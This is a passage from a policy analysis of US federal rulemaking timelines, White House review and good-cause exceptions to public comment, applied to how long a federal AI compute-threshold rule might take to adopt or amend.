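Two groups with opposite politics have measured rulemaking time from a rule's first listing in the Unified Agenda to include some of the work done before the proposal.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, looked at 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 and found that the median time to publication was 401 days. Six took more than ten years. Cato concluded that the process has, if anything, too few barriers.

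The consumer group Public Citizen reached the opposite conclusion using a much larger set of 18,146 completed rules. Weissman (2016) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Robert Weissman* that economically significant rules, the same $100 million class, took 2.4 years on average. Those that began with an advance notice, an optional step in which an agency asks for information before it drafts a proposal, averaged 4.4 years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) averaged 3.8 years for its economically significant rules.

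In 2009 GAO measured from an even earlier point by asking agencies when they had begun work on 16 major or otherwise significant rules. The rules took just over four years on average. FDA averaged seven years, EPA five and a half, the Transportation Department just over three, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules did not go through White House review, just over one. Each agency's average is rough because it covers only four rules, and the starting dates are the agencies' own best estimates.

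The slowest well-documented agency is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards. The 58 significant standards it issued from 1981 through 2010 took an average of 7 years and 9 months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years (GAO, *Workplace Safety and Health*, 2012). The most important rules that FDA published from 2000 to 2012 took about as long, with a median of 7.3 years (Medical Xpress, 2014).

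| Study | Rules | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRTracker | 100 rules, two years to early 2026 | Proposal | Final rule published | Median 168 days |
| Yackees' government-wide data, in The Regulatory Review | Rules since 1983 | Proposal | Final rule issued | Median 12 months, mean 18 |
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior, 1976–1990 | Proposal | Final rule published | 65% within a year, 90% within two |
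| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First agenda listing | Final rule published | Median 401 days |
| Weissman | 736 economically significant rules, 1996–2016 | First agenda listing | Rule completed | Mean 2.4 years |
| GAO, four agencies | 16 major or significant rules, 2006–2008 | Agency's estimate of when work began | Final rule published | Mean just over 4 years |
| GAO, OSHA | 58 significant standards, 1981–2010 | First public notice of the work | Final rule published | Mean 7 years 9 months |
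| Medical Xpress | FDA's most important rules, 2000–2012 | Phase before the proposal | Final rule | Median 7.3 years |

### Why the estimates differ

Different starting points explain much of the spread. Cato and Public Citizen used the same starting point and nearly the same class of rule, but their figures differ by more than a year, mainly because Cato reported a median and Public Citizen a mean.

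Of Cato's 361 rules, 167 took less than a year, 154 took between one and five years, 34 took between five and ten, and 6 took longer. If the rules in these groups averaged 0.6, 2.5, 7 and 12 years, the mean for the whole set would be roughly 2.2 years, close to Public Citizen's 2.4. Cato and Public Citizen largely agree on the facts. A typical expensive rule takes a little over a year from its first listing, and a large minority take far longer.

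The average also depends on which agencies are included. The Department of Health and Human Services wrote 262 of the 736 economically significant rules that Public Citizen studied, and took an average of 1.7 years on each. Many of its rules are annual updates to Medicare payment rates. Without the department, the average rises to about 2.7 years.

These durations cover only rules that agencies finished. Weissman also counted 6,165 unfinished rulemakings, which were already 3.2 years old on average. *Rulemakers’ Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies* (Liu, 2024) studied rulemakings from 1999 to 2023 and estimated that 70% to 90% of proposals become final rules, depending on who leads the work.

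The agenda is also an imperfect starting point. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda* found that about a quarter of the proposed rules it studied appeared in the Federal Register without an earlier agenda entry announcing a proposal. Cato's set included 22 rules that agencies published in final form before listing them on the agenda. Removing these raises its median to 440 days.

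None of the studies counts the time that lawsuits take after a rule is published. Cato left it out because it wanted to measure the agencies' own process.

### Where the time goes

Agencies do most of the work on a rule before they propose it. The 16 timelines that GAO collected average about 2.6 years before the proposal and 1.6 years after it. OSHA's standards took 54 months before the proposal and 39 months after. EPA's internal tracking similarly lists 14 milestones up to the proposal and only four or five afterwards.

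Counting from the proposal can make a rulemaking that took years look fast. One example in the GAO sample is EPA's rule on emissions of the sterilizing gas ethylene oxide. EPA published the final rule six months after the proposal, but it had already worked on the rule for three years and eight months.

OSHA's procedure shows what agencies do during those years. After announcing that it is considering a standard, the agency meets with employers, unions and other interested groups. It assesses the risk and may have to send that assessment to outside scientists. It then has to show that every affected industry can meet the standard, technically and financially, which means learning how each industry uses the chemical or machine in question. Much of this information comes from workplace visits, which generally require the employer's consent. If OSHA needs a survey, writing one and getting White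 House approval takes at least a year. The agency must also estimate costs and benefits, and it may have to convene a panel of small businesses, which adds several months. Only then can it send a draft to the White House and publish it.

Like OSHA, an agency writing a first AI risk threshold would depend on companies' cooperation for information, unless Congress gave it the power to demand figures on training compute and the results of safety tests.

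In Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, the law professor Dan Farber divides the possible causes of delay into technical difficulty, required procedure and politics, and says there is no hard evidence on their relative weight. He estimates that formal White House review accounts for only 3% to 9% of the total time for economically significant rules. He also finds the 4.4-year figure for rules with an advance notice hard to interpret, because the notice may slow a rule down, or agencies may issue one mainly when they already expect a difficult rule.

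Agencies can finish rules faster when those rules have priority. In 2010 Congress passed two very large laws, the Dodd-Frank Act on finance and the Affordable Care Act on health insurance. By the end of 2012, agencies had finished 61 major rules under them, according to the Cato Institute. At OSHA, the nine standards for which Congress or a court set a time frame took 55 months on average, while the other 49 took about 100 months. Part of the difference came from Congress waiving some of the procedure for at least three of the nine. Prioritizing one rule can also delay others. OSHA officials told GAO that when the agency turned its attention to one standard, several others stalled.

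How an agency organizes its staff may also affect how long a rule takes. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Carrigan and Mills, 2019) examined economically significant rules that agencies sent to the White House between 2007 and 2010. In some agencies, the program office wrote the rule and then sent it to lawyers and economists for approval. Others put all these people on one team from the start. Each additional type of specialist on the core team was associated with a drop of more than 30% in the number of days from White House submission to final rule.

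The faster rules did worse in court, though. Courts were over 7 percentage points more likely to strike down some part of a rule that was one standard deviation quicker. These are correlations, and a rushed political priority might be both quick and legally weak for reasons unrelated to its team. Still, they count against assuming that an agency can speed up without added legal risk, and they bear on the agility claim's fourth premise, that courts will let the change stand.

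Liu found that officials who had worked outside the federal government finished a larger share of their proposals, while longer government service made no difference. This correlation gives some support to hiring engineers and researchers from AI companies, though Liu measured whether officials finished rules, not how quickly they did so.

### How much of a proposal survives

Delay after the proposal would do less harm if developers could use the proposal to start preparing. *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey's 2026 analysis on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, suggests that preparing this early would be risky. Leahey wrote software to extract every sentence that tells someone what they must, must not or may do. The software splits each of these obligations into the actor, the verb, the action and its object, then looks for a match in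 the final rule.

Across 954 pairs of proposed and final rules, 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognizable form. Roughly 13,700 disappeared and about 2,050 reappeared with changes. The final rules also contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the proposal. Fewer than 1% of the surviving obligations changed from "must" to "may" or the reverse. Treasury kept about 57% of its proposed obligations, and Interior kept about 19%.

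Leahey concludes that notice and comment works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing. The numbers may exaggerate this because the software compares wording. If an agency rewords a sentence thoroughly without changing what it requires, the software counts the old obligation as removed and may count the new one as added. Agencies also sometimes split one proposal into several final rules, as the Yackees found at Interior, and an obligation that moved to a second rule could look as if it had been dropped. One third therefore probably underestimates how much survives in substance.

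Even so, a developer that built its compliance program around a proposal would be taking a risk. For an AI risk threshold, the details most likely to change, such as the method for counting training compute, also determine who must comply. A company near the threshold might not know whether the rule covers it until the agency publishes the final version.

### The ossification debate

Many legal scholars think rulemaking was once quick and has become slower and more difficult. The law professor Thomas McGarity gave this view, called the ossification thesis, its classic form in a 1992 article. As Yackee and Yackee summarize the argument, judges, presidents and Congress each began imposing their own idea of good regulation on agencies in the mid-1970s. Judges examined agencies' reasoning much more closely, presidents demanded cost-benefit analysis and review, and Congress required further studies.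 If the thesis is right, we would expect agencies to write fewer rules, take longer over them, abandon more proposals and turn to informal policy statements, which need no public comment.

At Interior, the first and third of these predictions failed. The department published over 50% more proposals and final rules per year after 1975 than before. It finished 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% before.

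The prediction about speed was more accurate, since the share of rules that Interior finished within 200 days fell by half. The Yackees reply that slower need not mean too slow. McGarity's example of a healthy process was the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s, which took one to two years from proposal to final rule, and his example of an unhealthy one took five years. Only 17 of Interior's rules, fewer than 1%, took five years. The extra time also produced longer rules and fuller responses to public comments. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the Service could respond to all public comments on a rule by stating that it had considered "all relevant matters presented." In 1986 it spent nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, across from the White House.

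This is good evidence about Interior's routine work, but Interior is a poor test of ossification. It wrote only 24 of the 736 economically significant rules in Public Citizen's data and finished them in 1.5 years on average, faster than almost any other department. Counting from the proposal also misses any delay that new requirements cause before it, and most of the time is spent in that earlier stage. If officials stopped proposing rules they expected courts to strike down, the share of proposals they finished would stay high. The Yackees acknowledge that they could not test for this.

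Government-wide evidence is also mixed. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell, 2007) used agenda records from 1983 to 2003 and found that agencies still did a great deal of notice-and-comment rulemaking, which counts against the thesis. But agencies were also issuing more rules without asking for comments first, which suggests that they found the ordinary procedure burdensome. Agencies still write many rules. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026) counted 340 final rules and 142 proposals in June 2026. However, only 33 rules that month were labeled "significant", so the total is not much evidence about the hard ones.

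It is also unclear whether hard rules are taking longer. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) reports that economically significant rules took 3.4 years on average if finished in 2015 and 3.8 if finished in the first part of 2016, up from 1.4 in 2001. Some of this increase arises because the data cover only rules that agencies both began and finished after 1995. A rule finished in 2001 could therefore have taken at most about five years, while one finished in 2016 could have taken twenty. OSHA's silica dust standard, finished in 2016, took more than 19 years, and no rule that slow could have appeared in the 2001 average. GAO's OSHA figures, which don't have this problem, show no steady trend: 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s.

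The ossification thesis is therefore too broad to describe federal rulemaking as a whole. It is much more accurate for the minority of rules that are expensive, technically difficult and opposed by companies with good lawyers. A first AI risk threshold would probably be one of them.

### A first AI threshold and a later amendment

A first threshold would probably take two and a half to four and a half years from the start of work to publication, based on Public Citizen's averages for economically significant rules and GAO's 16 case studies. These are better guides than the 12-month median, which starts at the proposal and mostly reflects familiar subjects. The upper end is more likely if the agency begins with an advance notice, a natural choice for a subject on which it has no experience. OSHA's record is too pessimistic a guide unless Congress also required proof, company by company, that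 developers could afford to comply.

The estimate could be too high if the White House made the rule a priority. The 2010 laws show that agencies can finish major rules within about two years of a statute when a president cares about them, and a deadline in the statute would probably help. Planning on this would be unwise, because a new president can drop a predecessor's priorities and a rulemaking of three or four years has a good chance of spanning a presidential election.

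A small amendment should be much quicker. Suppose the agency has already settled how to count training compute and wants only to raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations. It could reuse its definitions and earlier analysis, and few developers would object to a lighter burden. The Yackees' 12-month median fits this case reasonably well, and six months from proposal to final rule would be possible. The closest match for the time from first listing to final rule is Public Citizen's average of 1.5 years for rules that were not significant.

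Lowering the threshold would be harder, though the amendment might be just as short. A move from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would bring in companies that the first rule did not cover, and they would have reason to oppose it. The agency would need evidence that the smaller models are dangerous, and the White House would probably treat the change as significant. In Public Citizen's data, comparable rules without an advance notice averaged 2.2 years from first listing, whether or not they reached $100 million.

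Those figures also leave out rules that agencies never start writing. In the early 1970s, OSHA used a temporary power to adopt many industry standards without public comment. By 2012 it had not updated the vast majority of them, despite decades of technological change, and its statute did not require it to. OSHA did revise its limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances in 15 months, the fastest of the 58 standards that GAO examined, but a court later threw out the entire update.

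## White House review of significant rules

A significant rule normally goes through White House review twice, once before the agency proposes it and again before it publishes the final version. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, sets the terms of review. Review is a minor step for many rules, and Dan Farber estimates that formal review takes only 3% to 9% of the total rulemaking time. But the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) has held some rules for years, and the President's priorities help to explain which ones.

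### From draft to clearance

Under the order, a rule is significant if it may do any of the following:

- affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm an industry, competition, jobs, public health or the like
- conflict with what another agency is doing or planning
- materially change the budgetary effect of benefits, grants, fees or loans
- raise novel legal or policy issues.

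President Biden raised the $100 million figure to $200 million, but President Trump has since returned it to $100 million, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations* (2026). Agencies tell OIRA which of their planned rules they consider significant. OIRA has 10 working days to disagree, and its decision is final.

The agency then submits its draft, an explanation of the need for the rule and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For a rule that meets the first test, the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits where feasible and compare the rule with reasonable alternatives. An OIRA desk officer circulates these documents to other agencies, White House policy councils and lawyers. These reviewers check that the draft fits the President's priorities, stays within the statute and rests on sound analysis, according to guidance from OIRA's acting head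 (Clark, 2025, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*). The agency answers their comments and revises the draft. Review ends when OIRA clears the draft or returns it with written reasons, or when the agency withdraws it. Disputes that OIRA can't settle go to the President or Vice President.

OIRA has 90 days to review a proposed or final rule, and 10 working days for an advance notice. The 90-day limit drops to 45 days if OIRA has already reviewed the same information and the underlying facts have not materially changed. A final AI rule would rarely qualify for the shorter limit, because the technology would have changed since the proposal.

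The order allows one extension of up to 30 days with the budget director's approval "and" an extension at the agency head's request. The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013) reads these as joint conditions, which would cap review at 120 days. The wording could also mean that an agency head may ask for more time without limit. A court is unlikely to settle the question, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The order lets an agency publish a rule once the time runs out, if OIRA has not returned it. Agencies seem to rarely do this, presumably because few agency heads want to defy the President.

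### The slowdown of 2012 and 2013

White House reviews took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, according to *Statement #18* (2013) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. The average rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. The statement draws on the best-known study of review times, Curtis Copeland's 2013 report for ACUS. The number of reviews longer than 90 days rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*.

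Copeland interviewed senior officials from 11 agencies and departments, who spoke anonymously. One reason they gave for delays was that some people in the White House did not want costly or controversial rules to come out in an election year. Seven current and former officials later told the Washington Post much the same, describing delays of up to a year in rules on health insurance, water pollution and silica dust. These officials had some incentive to blame the White House for their agencies' delays. Copeland's interviewees also mentioned slower consultation between agencies and a smaller OIRA staff. Still, OIRA finished about four dozen reviews in 2013 that had lasted more than a year, which is roughly what we would expect if officials had held rules back until after the 2012 election.

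The backlog shrank after Howard Shelanski became head of OIRA in June 2013 and promised to deal with the oldest reviews. By March 2014, the number pending for more than a year had fallen from 38 to 21, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014). Fourteen of those were more than two years old. The oldest, at more than three years, was an EPA proposal to make companies report on nanoscale materials. That delay is an uncomfortable precedent for AI reporting rules, which would also cover a new technology.

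Reviews have never again been as quick as they were before 2012. From 2016 to 2025, the yearly average was between 59 and 81 days, according to OIRA figures compiled in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026).

### What the official averages leave out

OIRA counts review time from formal submission, but it often begins reviewing a draft earlier. Some of the officials Copeland interviewed needed OIRA's permission to submit a rule, and sometimes got it only after making every change OIRA wanted. The Center for Progressive Reform, which wants OIRA to have less power, calls the meetings held before submission "Mother-may-I" meetings. This informal review often took months, and in one case more than a year, even for rules with a deadline from Congress or a court. OIRA then cleared some economically significant rules within a day or two of formal submission, so rules that had been through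 a long informal review could appear in the records as the fastest. OIRA still encourages early contact. In guidance to agencies, Clark said that more coordination before submission gives a rule a better chance of clearing in under 90 days.

The averages also cover only reviews that have ended. If OIRA clears nine rules in 30 days each and holds a tenth for three years, the average stays at 30 days until OIRA releases the tenth, then jumps to about 137. The 140-day average in 2013 partly reflected earlier delays, since OIRA was clearing old rules at the time. Withdrawals can hide delay too, because the count starts over when an agency withdraws a stalled draft and resubmits it later.

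Each average covers one review, but most significant rules need two. The figures also exclude the time an agency spends preparing an analysis it expects OIRA to accept.

### Independent agencies lose their exemption

For three decades the order did not cover independent regulatory agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In February 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14215 extended it to them. They must now send OIRA their rules at every stage, and their guidance documents, so that it can decide which are significant. Congress could once have kept an AI regulator out of White House review by making it independent, as it did with the SEC, whose rules were the fastest in GAO's small sample. Under the 2025 order, the statute creating the agency would have to exempt it from review.

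So far the added delay has usually been short. By mid-August 2026, OIRA had cleared 13 SEC rules that year in 7 to 46 days, with a median of 22, according to *Crypto's Flagship SEC Rule Has Sat at the White House Since March* (2026). A fourteenth rule, on how companies may sell crypto assets, had been under review for 147 days. The SEC had scheduled a public vote on the proposal for August 14 but canceled it the day before. Review adds about three weeks at each stage for a typical rule, but an agency can't be sure that its own rule won't take much longer.

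### Faster review for deregulation

In October 2025 OIRA set shorter review limits, but only for rules that reduce or remove regulation. According to Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation*, the memorandum allows 28 days for most deregulatory actions and 14 for repealing rules that are "facially unlawful." For these rules, it also drops many of the usual consultations, accepts benefits such as "private liberty" that have no dollar value, and encourages agencies to skip prior public comment. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) quotes Clark's complaint in the memorandum about "significant costs associated with the ossification of the regulatory process."

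The limits are defaults, and Regulation Writers quotes a passage that allows more time for technically complex rules and rules likely to be challenged in court. For example, the review of the SEC's crypto rule had already lasted more than five times the 28-day limit, even though the rule would probably loosen the law by letting some companies raise money without full registration.

It is too early to see the memorandum's effect in the yearly figures. Reviews averaged 78 days in 2025, down slightly from 81 in 2024. Economically significant rules averaged 40 days and other significant rules 89. The larger rules may be quicker because many are routine and have fixed dates, such as the yearly updates to Medicare payments. No full-year average exists yet for 2026. On August 14 the 141 pending reviews had a median age of 35 days, but this can't be compared with the averages because those reviews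 were unfinished.

A President's interest can speed up review of a rule. In 2025 President Trump called for letting public companies report their results twice a year instead of quarterly. The SEC's proposal reached the White House on March 27, 2026, and cleared review about a month later, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Proposal Clears White House Review* (2026). OIRA has not explained why it held the crypto proposal, which had arrived a week earlier, so the contrast is not conclusive. But together with the election-year delays and the October memorandum, it suggests that review is fast mostly when the White House wants the rule and has no internal disagreement about it.

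This would make an AI risk threshold easier to loosen than to tighten. Raising it from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would probably count as deregulatory, so two reviews at the limit would take 56 days, while the reviews for lowering it to 10^25 could take 180 days. A President who wanted stricter AI rules could reverse the preference with a new memorandum, without notice and comment.

### Whether review is worth the delay

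Supporters of review value its coordination of agencies. An AI regulator might define a frontier model one way and the Commerce Department another for export controls, and neither has the authority to settle the definition for both. Review also gives an elected President control over unelected officials. President Obama described review as a "dispassionate and analytical 'second opinion'" on agency actions. A second opinion could help with an AI threshold by catching a badly chosen measure before the agency published it.

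In *Presidential Influence over Agency Rulemaking Through Regulatory Review*, Ketcham-Colwill (2015) objects that in practice review involves indefinite delay, little transparency and no accountability. The Center for Effective Government adds that a small office made up mainly of economists and lawyers can rewrite technical standards that took experts years to develop. According to a Center for Progressive Reform count cited by ProPublica, 84% of the EPA's proposed rules from 2001 to 2011, and 65% of other agencies', contained changes that OIRA had suggested. The count does not show whether the changes improved the rules.

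ACUS supports review but warns that an agency's scientific assessments can go out of date while a rule waits. This is a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects. In 2025, reviews of significant rules that were not economically significant averaged 89 days, so two such reviews would take about six months. At METR's recent doubling time, the tasks that AI models can complete become about 2.6 times as long in that period. Like public comment, the second opinion that review provides is therefore most useful when the agency is first choosing what to measure.

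### Why an AI threshold would be significant

A first AI risk threshold would almost certainly be significant because it would raise novel policy issues, even if it cost companies less than $100 million a year. Under Clark's guidance, that criterion is broad and includes rules that raise concerns under the major questions doctrine, by which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize rules of great economic or political importance. The guidance also mentions federalism, which would come up if a federal threshold displaced state AI laws. A later amendment that only raised the threshold slightly might escape review, but OIRA would decide.

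### Costs and benefits of a rare catastrophe

If the rule were also economically significant, the agency would need a full cost-benefit analysis. It would have to predict what happens without the rule, including how AI develops and which safety tests companies would run anyway. It would then estimate how much the rule improves on that future, and repeat the estimate for stricter and looser thresholds. For a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, the expected net benefit per year is

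*p* × *r* × *L* − *C*,

where *p* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe without the rule, *r* is the share of that risk the rule removes, *L* is the loss in dollars, and *C* is the yearly cost of the rule.

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The table compares three thresholds, using invented costs and effects.

| Threshold (operations) | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Net benefit if *p* is 1 in 10,000 | Net benefit if *p* is 1 in 1,000 | Net benefit if *p* is 1 in 100 |
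|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | $100 million | 30% | −$70 million | $200 million | $2.9 billion |
| 10^26 | $250 million | 50% | −$200 million | $250 million | $4.75 billion |
| 10^25 | $900 million | 60% | −$840 million | −$300 million | $5.1 billion |

The best choice is no rule at the lowest risk, 10^26 at the middle risk, and 10^25 at the highest. The decision therefore depends on *p*, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. Experts could easily disagree about *p* by a factor of ten or more. Estimates of *r* would be nearly as weak, because nobody has observed such a rule preventing harm.

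This gives reviewers a lot of discretion. One who likes the rule can accept a rough range for *p*, while one who dislikes it can keep asking for better evidence that the agency cannot get. Copeland's report lists requests for extensive extra data and analysis among the problems with review. The guidance also calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion. Every threshold in the table is above $1 billion if *p* is 1 in 100, so an agency that thought AI was more dangerous would have to do more analysis before it could act.

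The agency could make the task easier by calculating how high the risk must be for the rule's benefits to exceed its costs. With the figures above, a threshold of 10^26 meets that test if *p* is greater than *C*/(*r* × *L*), or 1 in 2,000 a year. Officials would then only have to judge whether the risk is higher than that, which is still hard but doesn't require an exact estimate. The order helps because it directs agencies to consider benefits they can't quantify.

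Congress could go further and forbid the agency to base the threshold on a comparison of costs and benefits. Clark's guidance would generally still require the agency to spend time on a cost-benefit analysis to inform the public, but the agency could not lawfully set the threshold on the grounds that costs exceed benefits.

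## Rules issued without prior public comment

An agency that cannot wait for public comments can sometimes publish a binding rule without them. It usually relies on good cause, the APA's exception for rules on which prior comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." The agency must include this finding and brief reasons for it in the rule. It can also use good cause to skip the 30-day and 60-day waits before a rule takes effect. In principle, an AI agency could publish a threshold and put it into effect the same day.

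The Act doesn't define the three grounds. GAO says agencies call comment impracticable when a statutory deadline or similar limit leaves no time for it, and contrary to the public interest when there is an emergency or a threat to safety. They call it unnecessary for technical corrections and for rules whose content a statute has already fixed. Judges rarely distinguish "impracticable" from "contrary to the public interest", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025).

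Skipping comment saves less time than one might expect, because most of the work on a rule comes before the proposal. The agency still has to study the problem and write the rule, and a significant rule still goes through White House review, though once instead of twice. Agencies moved much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic partly because they did less analysis. Of their 55 major pandemic rules, 18 (33%) included information on economic effects, compared with 93% of the major interim final rules they issued before or after the emergency.

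### Interim and direct final rules

Most agencies that skip prior comment still invite comments after publication. An interim final rule takes effect first and stays in force while the agency reads the comments and decides whether to issue a final version. A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless someone files an adverse comment. If someone does, the agency withdraws the rule and normally starts again with a proposal.

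Two recent rules illustrate the timelines. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) is an interim final rule on immigration appeals. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists its dates in *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations*. The Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement's *Scope of Federal Regulations Implementing the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act* (2025) is a direct final rule that rescinds regulations the agency considers obsolete.

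| | Interim final rule (immigration appeals) | Direct final rule (surface mining) |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 6, 2026 | November 24, 2025 |
| Comments due | April 8, 2026 (day 61) | December 24, 2025 (day 30) |
| Planned effective date | March 9, 2026 (day 31) | January 23, 2026 (day 60) |
| Effect of a serious objection | Agency may answer it in a later final rule | Agency withdraws the rule |

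The timeline for a direct final rule can be shorter. The FCC allows only ten days for objections, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Some agencies also publish an ordinary proposal on the same day, so that they lose little time if someone objects. Agencies did this for all 12 major direct final rules that GAO examined, and withdrew none of them. Eleven of the 12 were Department of Energy rules under a statute that allows direct final rules for energy and water conservation standards.

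A direct final rule would seldom work for a disputed AI threshold, because a single serious objection from a developer or an advocacy group could stop it. An interim final rule is more promising, and agencies already use such rules to change thresholds. Newsroom America reported that in September 2026 bank regulators used one to raise an asset threshold from $3 billion to $6 billion, so that more community banks would qualify for less frequent examinations.

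### How courts test a finding of good cause

Courts decide for themselves whether an agency had good cause, and they read the exception narrowly. The House committee that worked on the APA wrote that the exception was not an "escape clause." Judges also value prior comment, partly because it gives them a record for reviewing the rule. Nearly every agency would like to finish its rules sooner, so a loose reading of the exception would make prior comment optional.

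An agency that claims an emergency needs evidence of a specific harm that would occur if it waited for public comment. In the 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration skipped comment on safety rules for helicopter tours in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months, and an appeals court approved. Other courts have rejected speculation about harm, appeals to an agency's expertise, and general statements that a statute protects public safety as justification. Ordinary compliance costs don't count either, because almost every rule imposes some.

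The agency must also act quickly. Courts have rejected claims of urgency from agencies that had waited six to eight months, and in one case two years. But in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted a vaccination rule for health care workers that had taken two months to prepare.

Announcing a rule in advance can sometimes cause harm. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, courts let officials impose price controls without notice, because sellers could have raised prices or held back oil before the controls began. Judges have been more skeptical in other cases. One appeals court refused to assume that pipeline companies would rush to build before stricter permit rules took effect, since such projects take a long time to plan. Another pointed out that advance notice of almost any rule will encourage some people to act before it applies. An AI agency might argue that developers would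 rush to release models ahead of a new threshold. This is fairly similar to the price control cases, because a developer can publish the weights of a finished model in a day, but the agency would still need evidence that developers were likely to do so.

Neither a statutory deadline nor a shortage of staff is enough by itself to justify skipping public comment, but the two together can be. In *Petry v. Block* (1984), the court accepted this combination from the Department of Agriculture, which had three full-time employees to write several complicated rules within a short period. An AI agency with a tight deadline and few technical staff could make the same argument, but relying on it would be risky.

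### How later comment can cure the defect

A court that finds no good cause usually cancels the rule. The agency can often avoid this by inviting comments on an interim final rule and then issuing a final version that responds to them. Many lower courts used to distrust this approach because officials may be unwilling to reconsider a decision they have already made. Some accepted later comments only if the agency could show that it had kept an open mind.

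The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Little Sisters of the Poor* (2020). It treated a request for comments in an interim final rule as equivalent to one in a proposed rule, and held that any technical violation was harmless. The final version of such a rule is therefore hard to challenge on the ground that the public commented too late.

A July 2026 ruling shows how issuing a final rule can protect an agency that skipped public comment. A year earlier, EPA had claimed good cause to skip comment on an interim rule delaying emissions deadlines for steel plants. It issued the final rule five months later, while a lawsuit against the interim rule was pending. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the lawsuit as moot because it could offer "no meaningful relief" even if EPA had lacked good cause. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*,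 object that an agency can get what it wants immediately this way and never have to defend skipping public comment.

The objection is strong, and it would apply equally to an agency that skipped prior comment to tighten AI rules. But the protection works only if the agency finishes the final rule before a court decides against the interim one.

### How often agencies skip comment, and how often they finish

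GAO's August 2026 study covered 1,177 major rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them (11%) as interim or direct final rules without a prior proposal. Of the 116 interim final rules, agencies cited good cause for 82 and relied on another APA exception or a separate statute for most of the others. For those 82, agencies said prior notice and comment would be contrary to the public interest 75 times, impracticable 53 times and unnecessary 13 times, often giving more than one reason. GAO did not judge whether these claims were justified.

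In ordinary years, the whole government issued two to ten of these rules. The number rose to 45 in 2020, then fell to 24 in 2021. Of the 55 rules that responded to COVID-19, 41 cited good cause, and 30 dealt with a single program of loans to small businesses. The pandemic is good evidence that agencies can act quickly when most people accept that there is an emergency and Congress explicitly waives the procedure. It is weaker evidence of how agencies would handle a danger that experts still dispute, and experts would probably dispute the danger of a new AI capability.

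GAO's 2012 report, which covered 2003 through 2010, found that agencies had issued 35% of major rules without a proposal. The later study's lower figure is not directly comparable, because it counted only rules labeled interim or direct final. Interim final rules alone fell from roughly 15% of major rules to 10%, even though the later period included the pandemic. Good cause remained the usual justification, cited in 77% of the rules without a proposal in the earlier study and 71% of the interim final rules in the later one. Agencies have become much more willing to ask for comments afterwards, doing so for 63% of the rules without a proposal in the earlier period and 115 of the 116 interim final rules in the later one.

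Agencies often do not follow these rules with a final version. GAO found no later final rule for 64 of the 116 rules. When agencies did issue one, they almost always documented how they had considered the comments. An analysis by the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, found that 69% of interim final rules from the Obama administration and 82% from the first Trump administration had no final version. Some of these rules may have been temporary or too recent to have one. Still, the APA does not make interim rules expire, so an agency that rushed out an AI threshold could easily leave a mistake in place for years. A bill introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress would have ended most such rules after 180 days unless the agency began ordinary rulemaking.

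### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

President Trump has tried to make skipping comment a standard way to deregulate. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, a memorandum of April 9, 2025, told agencies to check their rules against ten Supreme Court decisions and repeal "facially unlawful" rules without comment where the good cause exception allowed. It argued that enforcing an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. The October 2025 memorandum that shortened White House review of deregulatory rules also said agencies were not using the exception enough. According to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025), that memorandum told agencies to claim good cause when they were convinced a rule was unlawful and had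 "a reasonably good chance" of winning on that point.

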